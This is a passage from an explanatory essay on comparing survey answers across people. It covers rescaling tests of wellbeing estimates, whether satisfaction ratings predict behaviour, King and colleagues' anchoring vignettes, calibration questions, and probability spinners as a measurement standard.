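Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some rescaling could reverse the direction of about 60 percent of them, but a rescaling with a C of up to 0.20 could reverse only about 25 percent. Most of these estimates concerned background variables that the papers hardly discussed. A plausible rescaling reversed almost none of the findings that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The risk extends beyond happiness. In the five leading economics journals, some rescaling could reverse 41 percent of estimates about wellbeing,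 44 percent about political preferences and 58 percent about trust.

The sizes of the effects were much less robust than their directions. In American data on 1.2 million people, assuming equal steps between answers, it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the unhappiness of being unemployed. If C can be as high as 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

In response to the slider evidence, Bond and Lang argue that happiness itself has only an order, so even if everyone spaces the numbers equally in their own mind, that scale is one of infinitely many that preserve the order. Physicists could also rescale temperature without changing which of two rooms is warmer, but they have good reasons to prefer some scales. For happiness, the best candidate for such a reason is people's own sense of distance. Researchers who accept that reason can rule out the extreme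 rescalings. Otherwise, they can compare averages only when no rescaling would change which one is higher.

### Whether the scores predict what people do

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's satisfaction ratings for their home, partner, job and health predicted whether they would move, separate, leave the job or go to hospital by the following year. They used surveys in Germany, Britain and Australia that followed the same people for 20 to 34 years. In nine of the 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted better than a set of facts about the person, such as income, education and family size. The margin was often tiny. In Germany, for example, the rating explained 9.1 percent of the variation in whether people moved house, and the set of facts explained 8.9 percent.

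These results make it hard to believe that the numbers are arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence about whether the steps between them are equal. Bond and Lang point out that test scores also predict later earnings, which doesn't show that each extra mark stands for an equal gain in knowledge.

The shape of the relationship is more relevant. The chance of leaving fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction, except for separations, where the line was more curved. If the chance of quitting a job falls in a straight line as true satisfaction rises, equal steps between scores would explain a straight line in the data. If quitting rises sharply only among the most miserable, the same line would mean that the steps at the bottom are unequal. Kaiser and Oswald compared each person with themselves over time, so lasting personal habits, such as always giving high scores, can't explain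 the pattern.

### Anchoring vignettes

None of this solves Anna and Ben's problem, because each of Kaiser and Lepinteur's rescalings applies equally to everyone. To compare people with different cut points, a researcher has to find out where those points are. King and colleagues do this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Every respondent rates these people on the same scale they use to rate themselves.

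One of their surveys asked how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, with five options from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The vignettes described people without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to act and is about to win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. The method has three steps:

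1. Respondents rate how much say they have themselves.
2. They rate how much say each person in the vignettes has, using the same options.
3. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among that respondent's ratings of the vignettes.

With only Alison and Moses, there are five possible positions, from 1 for below Moses to 5 for above Alison. A respondent who claims "a lot of say", but gives Moses "some say" and Alison "unlimited say", is between the two and gets a 3. Another who claims only "some say", but gives Moses "no say at all" and Alison "little say", is above both and gets a 5. The correction reverses their order. It also doesn't require equal steps, because the new scores only rank respondents.

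King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in government, and had them rate the say of fictional people on the same scale. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and the Chinese had done nothing comparable, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say. Correcting for how respondents rated the fictional people reversed this result. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a fictional man who could not vote and felt that no one in government cared about his problem.

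The method relies on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the options in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if respondents apply a stricter standard when saying that they have "a lot of say" than when saying that Alison does. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error. It failed when King and colleagues tested a health question about someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be odd or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

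King and colleagues checked the vignettes by estimating how much say each one described, using a model that did not assume any order. The five came out in the intended order, with Alison highest and Moses lowest. But this check would miss a misreading shared by a whole country. If everyone in one country thought all five people had somewhat more say than people elsewhere thought, the order would be the same but the comparison between countries would be wrong.

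King and colleagues tested both assumptions at once by comparing people's answers with their measured eyesight. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye test. The Chinese respondents had clearly worse eyesight. On average they saw at 6 metres what a person with normal vision sees at 10.8, compared with 8.0 for the Slovaks. The uncorrected answers showed no difference between the countries, while the corrected ones showed that the Chinese saw worse. This is good evidence for the method, but only about the direction of one difference, and researchers who study opinions have no similar objective measure to check answers against.

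Bond and Lang doubt that vignette equivalence often holds for happiness, because people want different things from life. Someone who loves solitude and someone who dreads it won't see the same level of happiness in a story about a person who lives alone. The same goes for many opinions. If a woman would sign a petition for the bridge but not pay higher taxes for it, a supporter and an opponent of the bridge may disagree about how strongly she agrees with building it.

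### Correcting for a person's habits

Vignettes take up a lot of space in a questionnaire because each topic needs its own set. King and colleagues use a statistical model that requires vignette answers from only some respondents, and *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* adds ways to choose the most useful vignettes.

A newer approach is to look for habits that a person carries from question to question. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If one person answers 60 and another answers 80 to the same calibration question, the difference comes from how they use the scale. After several such questions, a researcher can estimate whether a person's answers run high or low and how widely they spread, then adjust that person's other answers.

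Among about 3,350 paid online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use that were related to demographic characteristics, which can distort comparisons between groups. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such characteristics explained very little of how unevenly people spaced the numbers. The two results are compatible because a person can space the numbers evenly and still rate everything two points higher than someone else does.

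### Why probability is the easier case

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, starts from the principle that measuring something means comparing it with a standard. Probability has such a standard. For everyone who understands the scale, 0 means that something can't happen and 1 means that it must. Between those ends, a spinner that is 70 percent yellow has the same chance of landing on yellow whoever looks at it, and turning ten more of its 100 sectors yellow always adds the same amount of probability.

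A researcher can find a person's cut point for "likely" by showing spinners with more and more yellow until the person starts to use the word. Spinners can also measure a person's belief about an event. The researcher asks the person to choose between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if the spinner lands on yellow, then changes the amount of yellow until the person doesn't mind which bet they get. If that happens at 70 percent yellow, the person's probability of rain is 70 percent, provided that they don't care about the rain itself. Dhami and Wallsten could check their translations of one student's phrases into another's because both students had described the same spinners.

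A standard lets researchers measure how differently people use probability words and correct for the differences. It doesn't make people use the words alike. For example, people still interpret "likely" in widely different ways.

Two people who both say they "completely agree" with building a bridge have each reached the top of their own scale, but a campaigner who has fought for it for years and a resident who has just heard a good speech about it may mean very different things. A researcher can show people a spinner with a 70 percent chance of winning and ask whether an event is more likely than that. No object represents 70 percent agreement, so people can't judge the strength of their opinions in the same way.

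People could instead say how much extra tax they would pay for the bridge, or how many hours they would spend campaigning for it. But €100 is a larger sacrifice for some people than for others, and people with small children have fewer hours to spare. Bond and Lang raise a similar objection to tying happiness to an outcome such as suicide. The conclusions may depend on which outcome the researcher picks, and it may be better to study that outcome directly.

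### Which conclusions survive

Differences in people's cut points have little effect on a comparison between groups if they are unrelated to group membership. Suppose opinions in two groups average 0.5 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and everyone answers "agree" above 0.55. Then 40 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second agree. If cut points vary from person to person around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. Random assignment makes cut points similar on average across groups, so an experiment usually gets the direction of an effect right unless the treatment itself changes what people mean by "agree".

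Comparisons between countries, generations or language groups are more fragile, because cut points may differ systematically between groups. The larger the gap in answers, the further apart the cut points must be to explain it. If opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a cut point that is 0.03 lower in one group turns 50 percent agreement into about 55 percent. If two groups have the same spread of opinions, their cut points would have to be 0.27 apart, or about 1.4 standard deviations, to produce 80 percent agreement in one and 30 percent in the other.

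In the Chinese and Mexican surveys, the vignette correction moved the difference between the countries by about one standard deviation. So a gap of 80 to 30 percent between two countries is fairly safe evidence that opinions differ, and a gap of 55 to 50 percent is almost no evidence. A gap of 65 to 40 percent would need vignettes or some other check.

Unequal steps between answers can undermine claims about size, such as that one policy raised support twice as much as another, because those claims depend on how the answers are scored. A finding that one group has the larger share above every step holds under any scoring that keeps the answers in order, as long as both groups share the same cut points.

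Comparing one person's answers over time avoids the differences between people. If Ben ticks "neither" this year and "agree" next year, and his cut point is still 0.75, his support has risen, wherever Anna's cut point is. A single change may only reflect vagueness, so a change that lasts over several surveys is better evidence. Even a lasting change doesn't show how much his support rose, or whether it rose more than the support of someone who moved from "agree" to "strongly agree".

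A person's cut points can also move. Bond and Lang compared British people with and without disabilities on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, they concluded that disabled people needed a much lower level of satisfaction to choose the top answers. If people lower their standards after becoming disabled, their ratings could recover while their satisfaction does not. Asking the same people to rate the same vignettes each year would help distinguish a real recovery from a change in standards.
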